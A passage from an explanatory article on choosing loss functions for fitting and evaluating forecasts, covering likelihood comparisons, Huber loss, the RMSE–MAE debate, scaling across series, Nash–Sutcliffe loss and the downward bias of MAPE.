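A modeller who doesn't know the noise distribution can compare the two likelihoods. Cataldo (2026), in *HALO*, recommends using the full formulas on validation data held back from fitting. Comparing the MSE with the MAE directly would be meaningless because they are on different scales. For the five months, with each distribution fitted to the data, $\log L$ is −16.9 for normal noise and −15.6 for Laplace noise, so the data are about 3.4 times as likely under Laplace noise. Replacing 20 with 200 raises the ratio to 7.4. The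 calculation is quick, but five observations are too few to prove much.

Both derivations also assume that the noise is equally large in every period. Electricity prices, for example, have calm and volatile stretches, and a jump that would be an outlier in a calm week is ordinary in a volatile one. Cataldo gave three neural networks an extra output that estimates the size of the noise for each forecast. Across five electricity markets, this lowered the MSE or MAE in 28 of 30 comparisons and cut the average MSE by 2.6% to 16.5%, depending on the network. Cataldo also cites an earlier study of four smaller networks, none of them forecasters, in which the same idea made single-number predictions worse.

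### What a wrong guess costs

Statisticians compare two estimates by their variance, which is how much they would scatter if someone repeated the sampling many times. The efficiency of one estimate relative to another is the inverse ratio of their variances. Jordan and Mania (2014), in *Asymptotic Relative Efficiency*, give the large-sample variance of the median as $1/(4nf(m)^2)$, where $f(m)$ is again the density at the median. The variance of the mean is the variance of the noise divided by $n$. Putting in the two noise distributions gives:

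| Noise | Variance of the mean | Variance of the median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\sigma^2/n$ | $1.57\,\sigma^2/n$ | Median about 64% as efficient as the mean |
| Laplace, scale $b$ | $2b^2/n$ | $b^2/n$ | Mean 50% as efficient as the median |

Under normal noise, the median of 100 observations is about as precise as the mean of 64. Cook's *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* reports that the median's variance is about 57% greater than the mean's in this case, so its standard deviation is about 25% greater. Under Laplace noise, the median needs only about 50 observations to be as precise as the mean of 100.

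Real noise is often mostly normal with a few bad points mixed in. In another post, Cook considers data in which 99% of the points have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a larger standard deviation. Once the larger standard deviation exceeds about 8, the median is more efficient than the mean. At 10, the median is about 24% more efficient by Cook's formula, and its advantage grows without limit as the bad points spread further. Using the median wastes at most 36% of the data if the noise is normal, while using the mean can waste almost all of it if there are bad points.

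These figures apply when the mean and median are equal, as they are under normal and Laplace noise. When they differ, comparing likelihoods cannot show whether a budget or a delivery promise should be based on the mean or the median.

### Huber loss

The statistician Peter Huber proposed a compromise in 1964. It treats small errors like squared error and large errors like absolute error, with a threshold $a$ between them:

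$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le a \\ a|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |e| > a \end{cases}$$

The constants make the two pieces join smoothly, since at $|e| = a$ both equal $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$ and have a slope of $a$. An observation's pull on the fit equals the size of its residual until that size reaches $a$, and stays at $a$ for larger residuals.

To fit a constant $c$ to the five months with a threshold of 3, start by guessing which months are beyond the threshold. Suppose that only the 20 is. It then pulls up with a strength of 3, and the pulls balance when

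$$(1 - c) + (2 - c) + (3 - c) + (4 - c) + 3 = 0$$

This gives 13 = 4$c$, so $c$ = 3.25. The residuals are −2.25, −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 16.75, so the guess was right. Changing 20 to 200 leaves the equation and the fit unchanged, because the fifth month still contributes 3. The same is true for any fifth value above 6.25.

The threshold decides how much protection there is:

| Threshold | Fit with 20 | Fit with 200 |
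|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 15 |
| 200 | 6 | 42 |

Huber loss gives a fit close to the median when its threshold is small and equal to the mean when the threshold is very large. A common rule is to set the threshold at 1.345 times the standard deviation of the noise, which keeps about 95% of the mean's efficiency when the noise is normal. But the ordinary standard deviation is based on squares, so an outlier can greatly raise the threshold meant to limit its effect. For the five months, the standard deviation is 7.1, which gives a threshold of 9.5 and a fit of 4.9. If the outlier is 200, the standard deviation is 79, the threshold rises to 106 and the fit rises to 29.

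The usual remedy is to estimate the spread with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. The distances from the median of 3 are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 17, so the median absolute deviation is 1. Multiplying it by 1.483, the factor Hodson gives for matching the standard deviation of normal data, and then by 1.345 gives a threshold of about 2 and a fit of 3. Replacing 20 with 200 changes neither the threshold nor the fit.

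A threshold can also come from what users care about. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose a score for its daily maximum temperature forecasts. The staff had two preferences. They preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because the public would judge a 9°C error about as harshly as an 8°C one. The scores were:

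| Errors (°C) | MAE | MSE | Mean Huber loss, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 9, 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 11.25 |
| 8, 4 | 6 | 40 | 13.5 |

The MAE does not satisfy the first preference, and the MSE does not satisfy the second. The bureau adopted Huber loss with a threshold of 3, which satisfies both.

Huber loss has a drawback that the bureau's example doesn't show. Its target, which Taggart calls the Huber mean, lies between the median and the mean, so for skewed data a Huber forecast is neither the average nor the typical value. Forecasting 3.25 for each of the five months gives a total of 16.25, but the shop sold 30.

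### What calibration studies have found

Wu and Liu (2014) compared four losses: the sums of squared errors, absolute errors, squared relative errors and absolute relative errors. In their hydrological case, they applied the Soil and Water Assessment Tool (SWAT), a widely used model of river basins, to the 1,400 km² basin of the Xunwu River in southern China. Both absolute losses beat both squared losses, and the sum of absolute errors did best, with "the least error and highest efficiency".

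The strength of this evidence depends on what "error" and "efficiency" mean. Hydrologists usually mean the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always forecasting the observed mean. On the fitting data, each fit does best on its own loss, as in the growth example, so the squared-error fit must have the highest Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and the absolute-error fit the least absolute error. The absolute-error fit could have the higher efficiency only if the search for the squared-error parameters stopped before finding the best ones, or if the efficiency was calculated on other data. A better result for absolute error would be convincing on new data, under measures that favour neither loss. Wu and Liu limit their recommendation to uses that emphasize neither high nor low values, such as managing water resources.

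Other studies give absolute error some support but do not show that it is best in general. Muleta calibrated the SWAT model to streamflow in an experimental watershed with nine losses and judged the results by 13 criteria. The outcome depended on the type of loss, and criteria based on absolute deviations were the most robust for judging how good a simulation was. Muleta also ran the model on simulated streamflow, for which the true parameters were known. Parameters far from the true ones still produced simulations with nearly perfect scores on several criteria, so a very good score does not show that the parameters are right. Haque and Kibria, in *Adoption of suitable objective functions for auto-calibration in eWater Source*, tried ten losses on catchments in Australia's Upper Hunter region, and no single one did best.

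### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Earth scientists have argued about these measures for two decades, mostly as ways of reporting a model's error. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called the root mean squared error (RMSE) an inappropriate measure of average error because it mixes the average size of the errors with how much the sizes vary and the square root of the number of errors. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have an MAE and an RMSE of 2, while errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 have the same MAE but an RMSE of 4. For $n$ errors, the RMSE can be anywhere from the MAE up to $\sqrt{n}$ times the MAE.

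Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that this proves only that the measures differ. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same RMSE as errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4, but the first set has an MAE of 2 and the second an MAE of 1. They also answered a claim that squared measures break the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The counterexample given for that claim applied to the MSE, and they proved that the RMSE obeys the rule.

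They argued mainly that the RMSE describes normally distributed errors well. When they generated such errors with a standard deviation of 1, the RMSE came within 5% of that value for samples of 100 or more. They wrote that outliers are part of the normal distribution, although discarding any that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest might be justifiable. They also preferred squared errors for fitting because absolute errors make slopes harder to calculate. But they did not call the RMSE superior, and they recommended reporting several measures.

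Hodson argued that neither supporters of the RMSE nor supporters of the MAE had justified their measure by likelihood. The RMSE is best for normal errors, the MAE for Laplace errors, and other measures for most other error distributions. He advised against routinely reporting both, since the likelihoods can show which one deserves more weight.

The journal published the referees' comments on *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* (2022) with Hodson's answers. One referee objected that Hodson had misrepresented Chai and Draxler as favouring the RMSE, and that evidence strong enough to choose one measure is rarely available. Hodson answered that Chai and Draxler say they are neutral and then list reasons to prefer the RMSE, and that a ratio of two likelihoods is easy to compute. He also pointed out that the outliers in Chai and Draxler's simulation came from a normal distribution,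 whereas robust statistics deals with outliers that the normal distribution cannot explain. He is right about this, because a simulation without bad data cannot show that bad data are harmless.

Another referee doubted that this was a debate, since Willmott had not answered Chai and Draxler. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura had restated their case in the earth-science magazine Eos in 2017, arguing that climate models are more accurate than their published RMSEs suggest, but they did not cite Chai and Draxler's 2014 paper. *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* (Robeson and Willmott, 2023) cites neither Chai and Draxler nor Hodson. It does address one traditional advantage of squared error, which is that it splits neatly into systematic and random parts. Its method splits the MAE into overall bias, a tendency to exaggerate or flatten highs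 and lows, and scatter.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for fitting. The number of observations stays the same while the parameters change, so the $\sqrt{n}$ problem disappears, and a measure that is hard to interpret can still lead to good parameters. The absolute error's missing slope is a minor problem, because it occurs only where a residual is exactly zero and standard fitting software handles it. Hodson's argument does apply to fitting, as long as the mean and the median are the same or the modeller has already decided which one the forecast should give.

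### Mistakes and events

A loss function doesn't show whether an outlier is a mistake. If 200 is a typing error for 20, it is best to correct it, and next best to remove it or use a robust loss. Removing a point only because the model fits it badly is riskier, because it makes the model look better than it is.

If the 20 is real, the right treatment depends on its cause. If the shop ran a promotion that month, a model with separate forecasts for ordinary and promotion months gives 2.5 and 20, and the outlier disappears under any of the losses. Hodson lists refining the model in this way first among the remedies. Deleting the 20 lowers the mean forecast from 6 to 2.5. If the cause is unknown and such a month might happen again, a budget based on that forecast would be far too low. Robust losses similarly reduce the effect of the 20. They suit data whose bad points are noise scattered around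 the same centre as the good ones, which is not true of sales peaks because they only go up.

Sometimes the outliers are the values that matter most. A flood-warning service cares about the few days when the river is highest, so a model that matches 360 quiet days and misses the flood has failed. Squared error's sensitivity to outliers is useful here, though it is dangerous when a gauge is faulty. *Tradeoffs among watershed model calibration targets for parameter estimation* describes the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency as emphasizing flood peaks and a modified version of it as emphasizing low flows, which would suit a planner worried about drought.

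Other users can tolerate a few large errors. *Cut-SOAP* (2026), a paper on predicting how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, evaluates its models with the MAE because their errors were not normally distributed. Its method is for screening many molecules quickly, and the paper argues that a few large errors are acceptable in exchange for many very accurate predictions.

Refitting the model with each observation left out in turn is a quick way to find the points that need this kind of judgement. Leaving out the 20 moves the mean from 6 to 2.5 and the median from 3 to 2.5, while leaving out the 1 moves the mean only to 7.25. If no single point changes the forecast enough to affect a decision, the cause of an unusual value hardly matters. If one does, it is worth finding out what happened that month before choosing a loss.

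## Dealing with data of very different sizes

Leaving out one observation at a time can also reveal points that largely determine a fit without being outliers. One example is the last step in the growth example, where sales were 10, 20, 40, 80 and 80. A month of flat sales is not unusual, but this one strongly affects the growth factor $g$ because the MSE and the MAE both give more weight to steps that start from larger numbers.

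### How size sets the weights within one series

Write $r_t = y_t / y_{t-1}$ for the growth ratio observed in each step. The residual is then

$$e_t = y_t - g\,y_{t-1} = y_{t-1}\,(r_t - g)$$

so the same gap between $g$ and the observed ratio gives a residual eight times as large for a step from 80 as for a step from 10. Setting the slope of the MSE to zero gives

$$g = \frac{\sum_t y_{t-1}\,y_t}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2} = \frac{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2\, r_t}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2}$$

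This is the average of the ratios, weighted by the square of the earlier value. The total absolute error is $\sum_t y_{t-1}|r_t - g|$, and the $g$ that minimizes it is the weighted median of the ratios, with the earlier value as the weight. The weighted median is the ratio at which the weights, added up from the smallest ratio to the largest, reach half their total.

| Step | Ratio | Weight under MSE | Share | Weight under MAE | Share |
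|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 2 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 7% |
| 20 to 40 | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 | 13% |
| 40 to 80 | 2 | 1,600 | 19% | 40 | 27% |
| 80 to 80 | 1 | 6,400 | 75% | 80 | 53% |

Under MSE, the last step carries 75% of the weight and pulls the average down to 1.247. Under MAE, it carries 53%, more than half, so it alone determines the weighted median. The MAE fit would be 1.5 if sales in the fifth month had been 120, and 10 if they had been 800.

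Any series that grows quickly has this problem. If a long series grows by a factor $G$ in every period, the last step's share of the weight is about $1 - 1/G^2$ under MSE and $1 - 1/G$ under MAE. For monthly growth of 10%, that is 17% and 9%. For a quantity that doubles each month, the last two steps carry about 94% of the weight under MSE, however many years of data the modeller has. The weight depends on size, not recency, so in a shrinking series the oldest steps get the most.

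### Leverage

An observation has high leverage when its input value is large or unusual enough to strongly affect the fit. Absolute error limits the effect of an unusual outcome but not the effect of high leverage.

Suppose that sales double every month, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, and someone types 200 instead of 20. The mistake affects two steps. The step from 10 to 200 has a ratio of 20 and a weight of only 10, so it barely affects the MAE fit. The step from 200 to 40 has a ratio of 0.2 and a weight of 200, which is 61% of the total. The MAE fit is therefore 0.2, a forecast that sales will fall by 80% every month. The MSE fit is also bad, at 0.54, but closer to the true value of 2.

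If the typing error had affected only the outcome of the first step, the MAE fit would have stayed at 2 and the MSE fit would have risen to 2.21. But in a one-step fit, almost every value is the outcome of one step and the input to the next, so a wrong value usually enters the fit twice. Huber loss is also sensitive to wrong inputs, because it limits the effect of the residual but not of the input that multiplies it. The unweighted median of the four ratios, 20, 0.2, 2 and 2, is still 2.

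### Noise that grows with the level

The weights in the MSE fit are the right ones if the noise is normal and equally large at every level of sales. That is often unrealistic, since a product that sells 1,000 a month usually varies by more units than one that sells 10. If the noise grows with the level, maximum likelihood divides each squared residual by the variance of the noise at that level, which takes weight away from the large values. For the growth example, three assumptions about normal noise give:

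| Assumed noise | Weight of each ratio | Share of last step | $g$ | Forecast three months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size at every level | Square of earlier value | 75% | 1.247 | 155 |
| Variance proportional to earlier value | Earlier value | 53% | 1.467 | 252 |
| Standard deviation proportional to earlier value | Equal | 25% | 1.750 | 429 |

The middle fit is the total of the four outcomes divided by the total of the four inputs, 220/150. It suits counts of independent events, whose variance is roughly equal to their mean. The last fit is the plain average of the ratios. When each version is fitted to the data, the sales figures are about seven times as likely under the last assumption as under the first, but four steps are too few to show which is right. With more data, plotting the size of the residuals against the fitted values shows whether the noise grows with the level.

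The noise can also depend on the model's own output, $g\,y_{t-1}$. In this case, dividing each residual by the output and minimizing the sum of squares gives $g = 1.857$, which is too high because raising $g$ also raises the divisor. The full likelihood includes a term that penalizes larger noise, which brings the estimate back to 1.75.

Fitting the logarithms of the data and minimizing percentage errors are other ways to reduce the weight of large values. Both also change the quantity that the forecast estimates.

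### Several series with shared parameters

Changing the units of a single series, for example from bottles to cases of twelve, does not change its fitted growth factor. Every residual is scaled by the same factor at every value of $g$, so the same $g$ still minimizes the loss. Huber loss is an exception because its threshold is in the units of the data and has to be rescaled with them.

This is no longer true when several series share parameters. Suppose that one product sells 1,000, 1,500 and 2,250 units in three months and another sells 10, 20 and 40. Fitted separately, their growth factors are 1.5 and 2, with no error. A company with thousands of products may want one growth factor for all of them, because each has too little data of its own. Under MSE, the weights add up to 3,250,000 for the large product and 500 for the small one, so the shared growth factor is 1.5001, almost the same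 as the large product's. The small product's forecast for next month is then 60 units, while its own growth factor would give 80.

If we record the large product's sales in hundreds, as 10, 15 and 22.5, only the units change, and its separate fit is still 1.5. But the shared MSE fit rises to 1.80, and the shared MAE fit rises from 1.5 to 2 because the small product now has a total weight of 30, against 25 for the large one.

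Differences in size between series also distort comparisons of forecasting methods. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* how Arnold Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in an early forecasting competition because it had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE). Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. Armstrong and Collopy also ranked 11 methods on five separate sets of 18 annual series and checked whether the rankings agreed. The most stable measure was the percentage of series on which a method beats a forecast of no change. They estimated that the RMSE would need 170 series to give rankings as reliable as that measure gave with 18.

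### Weights set by hand or by measurement error

The most direct remedy is to multiply each series' errors by a weight. The help pages of Vensim, a program for simulating systems such as populations and economies, describe a model with two outputs, the percentage of US dwellings with electric power and the US population. Without weights, the square of a 1% error in a population of 200 million is more than a billion times the square of a 50-point error in the percentage. The suggested weights are 0.25 for the percentage and 0.0000003 for the population.

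These weights are roughly one divided by the standard deviation of each output's prediction error. With them, an error of 4 percentage points counts the same as an error of about 3.3 million people. A modeller who trusts the census more than the electricity survey can raise the population's weight, so the weights can depend on confidence in the data as well as on units.

With only one variable, the weight rescales the score but doesn't change an ordinary fit, according to Vensim. With Kalman filtering, which corrects the model's state as each observation arrives, the weight is the variance of the measurement error, so a larger weight makes the data count for less rather than more. Weights chosen for one kind of fit will therefore have the opposite effect in the other.

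Software can also estimate the weights during fitting. MathWorks offers an option that weights several outputs by the inverse of the estimated variance of their errors, and describes this as optimal in the maximum likelihood sense. If the errors of two outputs are unrelated, the option is equivalent to minimizing the product of the two outputs' MSEs. Changing the units of one output multiplies this product by a constant, so it doesn't affect the fit.

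But multiplying gives zero whenever one factor is zero. For the two products above, this happens at $g = 1.5$ and $g = 2$, so the fit would match one product perfectly and ignore the other. Real data rarely allow a perfect fit, but multiplying still favours whichever series fits best. Armstrong and Collopy faced a similar problem with the measure they recommended for fitting one model to many series, the geometric mean of the ratio between each error and that of a no-change forecast. A single zero error makes the mean zero, so they replaced any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01.

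### Dividing by the variance of the series

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the hydrologists' measure from the calibration studies, scales a model's squared errors by the variance of the series. In symbols, with $\bar{y}$ for the mean of the observations:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

An NSE of 1 means a perfect fit, 0 means the model does no better than forecasting the mean, and a negative value means it does worse. In the growth example, the four outcomes are 20, 40, 80 and 80, so the denominator is 2,700. The MSE fit has an NSE of 0.41, and $g = 2$ has an NSE of −1.37.

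The denominator of the NSE does not depend on the model's parameters, so maximizing NSE on a single series gives the same fit as minimizing MSE. INRAE's *Efficiency & Error Metric*, part of the manual for a river model, lists both as calibration options.

When one model is fitted to many rivers, it matters whether each river's errors are scaled by how much its flow varies. In *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors*, Kratzert and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to predict the flow of 531 US rivers. Under MSE, large rivers in wet regions would have dominated the training, so they divided each river's squared errors by (s + 0.1)², where s is the standard deviation of that river's flow. The 0.1 keeps rivers with almost constant flow from getting enormous weights. The new loss improved performance overall, especially on the rivers that the network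 predicted worst, but they judged this mainly by each river's NSE, which favours the new loss. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a paper on forecasts of extreme river flows, uses the same loss.

### Dividing by the error of a naive forecast

A naive forecast repeats the last observed value. Its average error on past data is another measure of a series' scale, and unlike the variance it stays small for a series that drifts far from its mean in small steps. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed dividing the forecast's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE on past data, to give the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

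$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of past observations and $h$ the number of forecasts. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast's errors are on average twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors on past data. MASE can handle zeros and negative values and is undefined only for a series that has never changed, but a series that has barely changed gets a very large weight.

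The M5 competition used a squared version. Makridakis and colleagues divided the mean squared error of each series' 28 forecasts by the naive forecast's mean squared error on past data, then took the square root. They started the past data at each product's first sale, because the zeros before launch would have made the naive forecast look too accurate.

The two products with a shared growth factor show how much depends on the divisor. All five rows use squared errors:

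| Scaling | Large product's share of the weight | Shared $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 1.50 |
| Large product recorded in hundreds | 39% | 1.80 |
| Divide by the variance | 82% | 1.59 |
| Divide by the naive forecast's squared error | 80% | 1.60 |
| Divide each residual by the previous month's sales | 50% | 1.75 |

Dividing by the variance or by the naive error removes the effect of units but does not give the products equal weight. The large product grows more slowly, so its divisor is small relative to its sales and its weight is large. Taking the square root of each product's error before averaging, as in the M5, changes the shared fit again, to 1.5, although it would not change the fit to a single series.

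None of these rows is correct in general, because the right weight for a product depends on how much its errors matter. Armstrong and Collopy point out that losses from poor stock control are in dollars rather than percentages, so the RMSE is more useful to decision makers despite its unreliability. Makridakis and colleagues removed the scale of each series, then weighted its score by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of past data, so that a retailer's most valuable series counted most.

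### Scale in neural networks trained on many series

Series with larger values can still have more influence on training when the software scales its inputs. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) examines large neural networks trained on data from many fields to forecast series they have not seen before. These networks usually divide each input series by a measure of its scale, $b$, such as its standard deviation. Many then convert the forecasts back to the original units before computing the loss. This conversion multiplies a series' effect on each training update by $b$ under MAE and by $b^2$ under MSE. Of the 21 models whose practice could be determined, 14 computed the loss in the original units.

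To isolate the effect, they took eight real data sets, multiplied the values in four of them by 10 and trained a network on all eight, repeating this with different choices of the four. When the loss was computed in original units, the average error on a data set over the course of training was 26.8% lower if its values had been multiplied. When the loss was computed on scaled values, the difference was below 0.002%.

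They then trained four larger networks with each loss and tested them on six collections of series. The scaled loss gave a lower MASE in all 24 comparisons. MASE also divides by each series' scale, which favours the scaled loss, but that loss still did better in 21 of 24 comparisons on a quantile-based measure. The benefit was much smaller for ordinary forecasting networks trained on less varied data, where the MASE fell by 1.9% on average.

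### What the averaged Nash–Sutcliffe loss targets

Dividing squared error by the variance can change which summary of the possible futures a forecast gives. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) proved in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* that the loss 1 − NSE, averaged over many series, is strictly consistent for a weighted mean of the possible future paths. Each path's weight is one divided by its sum of squared deviations from its own mean, so steady paths count for more than variable ones.

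Suppose a river's flow over the next two days is equally likely to be 1 and then 3, if it stays dry, or 10 and then 30, if it rains. The mean forecast is 5.5 and then 16.5. Nash–Sutcliffe loss divides each path's squared error by the sum of its squared deviations from its own mean, which is 2 for the dry path and 200 for the wet one. The dry path therefore gets 100 times the weight, and the forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 1.1 and then 3.3. A reservoir manager who used this forecast to estimate the average inflow would expect far too little water.

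The weighted and ordinary means agree when the weight is uncorrelated with the flow on every day. Tyralis and Papacharalampous give two main situations in which this happens, exactly or nearly:

- The possible paths are symmetric around one constant level, as with independent normal noise around a fixed mean.
- The series is long, and its variance settles to the same value whichever path occurs. Some further conditions apply, and for skewed data the convergence can be slow. In their simulations with log-normal data, the two means still differed after 100 time steps.

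If a series is either dry and steady or wet and variable for its whole duration, the two means remain different however long it is. They differ because the divisor is computed from the same values the model is forecasting. A divisor computed only from past data is the same for every possible future, so the expected squared error divided by it is still minimized by forecasting the ordinary mean.

The difference can be large in real data. Tyralis and Papacharalampous calculated one shared value for each day from 20 years of daily flows in ten French rivers. The ordinary mean averaged 1.28 millimetres a day and the weighted mean 0.81, because the river with the least variation had 54% of the weight. They then fitted one model to all ten rivers, using the flow on the previous two days and the time of year, and tested it on ten later years. Fitting with the Nash–Sutcliffe loss instead of squared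 error lowered the Nash–Sutcliffe loss on the test years by 7.9% and raised the squared error by only 0.09%. The choice of loss mattered less for this model, probably because recent flow predicts most of the next day's flow, so changing the weights has little effect.

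## Percentage errors, low forecasts and division by zero

The Nash–Sutcliffe loss changes what a forecast estimates because its divisor comes from the values that the model is forecasting. The MAPE also does this, dividing each error by the corresponding observed value. The result is a percentage that any manager can read, but fitting with the MAPE pulls forecasts down, and the MAPE is undefined when an observed value is zero.

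### The MAPE as a weighted MAE

The observed values are fixed while the parameters change, so dividing by them is the same as giving each absolute error a fixed weight:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_t \frac{1}{|y_t|}\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|$$

de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, point out that any software that fits medians and accepts a weight for each observation can therefore fit with the MAPE. The best constant forecast is the weighted median, with weights of one over the observed value. For the five months of sales, the weights are:

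| Sales | Weight | Cumulative share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 100% |

The cumulative share passes half at 2, so the MAPE fit is 2. Raising the forecast to 3 would add 100 percentage points to the first month's error and 50 to the second's, but cut only 33, 25 and 5 from the other three.

In the growth example, the percentage error of a one-step forecast depends only on the observed growth ratio, $r_t$:

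$$\frac{|y_t - g\,y_{t-1}|}{y_t} = \frac{|r_t - g|}{r_t}$$

The weight of each ratio is one over the ratio, so it doesn't depend on the level of sales. The three doublings have a weight of 0.5 each and the flat month has a weight of 1. The flat month therefore has 40% of the total weight, compared with 53% under MAE, and the weighted median is 2.

The MAPE gave the highest forecast in that example even though it favours low values. The flat month was one step in four but had 40% of the weight, and the three doublings were just enough to outweigh it. If sales had been 10, 20, 40 and 40, with two doublings and one flat month, the weights would have tied, and every $g$ from 1 to 2 would have had the same MAPE of 33%.

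Small values can also decide which of two sets of forecasts looks better. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three scenarios for a set of areas. In the first, the prediction for every area has an error of 2%. In the second, the error shrinks in every area except the smallest, and the MAPE rises to 2.5%. In the third, most areas improve on the first scenario but the largest gets much worse, and the MAPE falls to 1.97%. A loss that gives more weight to large areas ranks the three scenarios in the opposite order.

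The same thing happened in a comparison of forecasting models in *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting* (de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). On yearly sunspot numbers, one model had an MSE two and a half times as large as another's but a slightly lower MAPE, 59% against 62%. The model with the lower MAPE came closer to the lowest points of the series, while the other followed the overall pattern better.

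### Why the MAPE rewards low forecasts

When the data are positive, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, which is the error of forecasting zero, but the error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. If sales are 10, a forecast of 0 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 400%.

Suppose that sales will be either 50 or 100. Forecasting 50 when sales are 100 gives an error of 50%, and forecasting 100 when sales are 50 gives an error of 100%. The higher forecast has the lower expected MAPE only if the chance of 100 is more than two in three. If sales were going to be either 50 or 500, the chance of 500 would have to be more than 10 in 11.

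Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, demonstrated the effect with a die. The average roll is 3.5. *Error measures* gives the expected MAPE of several forecasts:

| Forecast of the roll | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 3.5 | 71% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 2 | 52% |

For rolls of a fair six-sided die, always forecasting 2 gives the lowest expected mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), but over 100 rolls it predicts a total of 200 when the expected total is 350. The textbook warns that a forecaster rewarded for a low MAPE might cut every forecast by, say, 10%.

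Relative error, which divides by the forecast, reverses the incentive because a high forecast increases the divisor. For the die, the best forecast becomes 5. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* (Jose, 2017, *Operations Research*) derives the best forecasts under both measures and shows that percentage errors can reward forecasts that are too low and relative errors forecasts that are too high. It then applies the measures to analysts' stock price forecasts, comparing ways of combining several forecasts into one. Methods that always gave a lower number than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, and methods that gave a higher number ranked better on relative errors. The choice of measure can therefore change which method an organization selects, even if no forecaster is trying to manipulate the score.

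### The best forecasts of a lognormal future

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution. Sales, incomes and river flows often look roughly like this. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the logarithm and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The best forecasts are:

| Loss | Best forecast | With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | $\exp(\mu + \sigma^2/2)$ | 1.65 |
| MAE | $\exp(\mu)$ | 1.00 |
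| MAPE | $\exp(\mu - \sigma^2)$ | 0.37 |

The first two are the mean and the median. The third is the median after dividing the probability density by the outcome, $y$. Write $z$ for the logarithm of $y$, so that dividing by $y$ means multiplying by $e^{-z}$. Completing the square gives

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)e^{-z} \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{(z-(\mu-\sigma^2))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

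This is a normal curve with the same spread, centred on $\mu - \sigma^2$ instead of $\mu$. Half of the reweighted probability lies on each side of that point, so the MAPE forecast is $\exp(\mu - \sigma^2)$.

With $\sigma = 1$, the outcome exceeds the MAPE forecast 84% of the time. The expected MAPE is 197% for the mean, 113% for the median and 68% for the MAPE forecast. Forecasting zero has an error of 100%, which is lower than the error of the mean or the median.

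Modern Forecasting credits Kolassa with observing that the mode, the most likely value, minimizes the MAPE for a lognormal distribution. This is true, but it doesn't hold for every distribution. For example, the density $y e^{-y}$ peaks at 1, but the forecast that minimizes the MAPE is 0.69, the median of the density $e^{-y}$ that remains after dividing by $y$.

### Values near zero

The MAPE fit is insensitive to large outliers. Replacing the 20 in the five months with 200 leaves it at 2. However, a single small value can determine the fit. If the lowest month is 0.1 instead of 1, its weight is 10, against 1.13 for the other four months combined, and the fit drops from 2 to 0.1. The fit changes abruptly when the lowest month's weight passes half the total. It is still 2 when that month is 0.9, but drops to 0.88 when that month is 0.88.

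If sales in the lowest month are exactly zero, every nonzero forecast has an infinite percentage error for that month. A forecast of zero gives 0/0, which is undefined. De Myttenaere and colleagues count it as 1, so a constant forecast of zero has a MAPE of 100%, the lowest of any constant forecast, whatever sales were in the other months.

They also worked out how rare small values must be for the expected MAPE to be finite. For a quantity $Y$ that is never negative, it is finite for every forecast if and only if $Y$ has no probability of being exactly zero and

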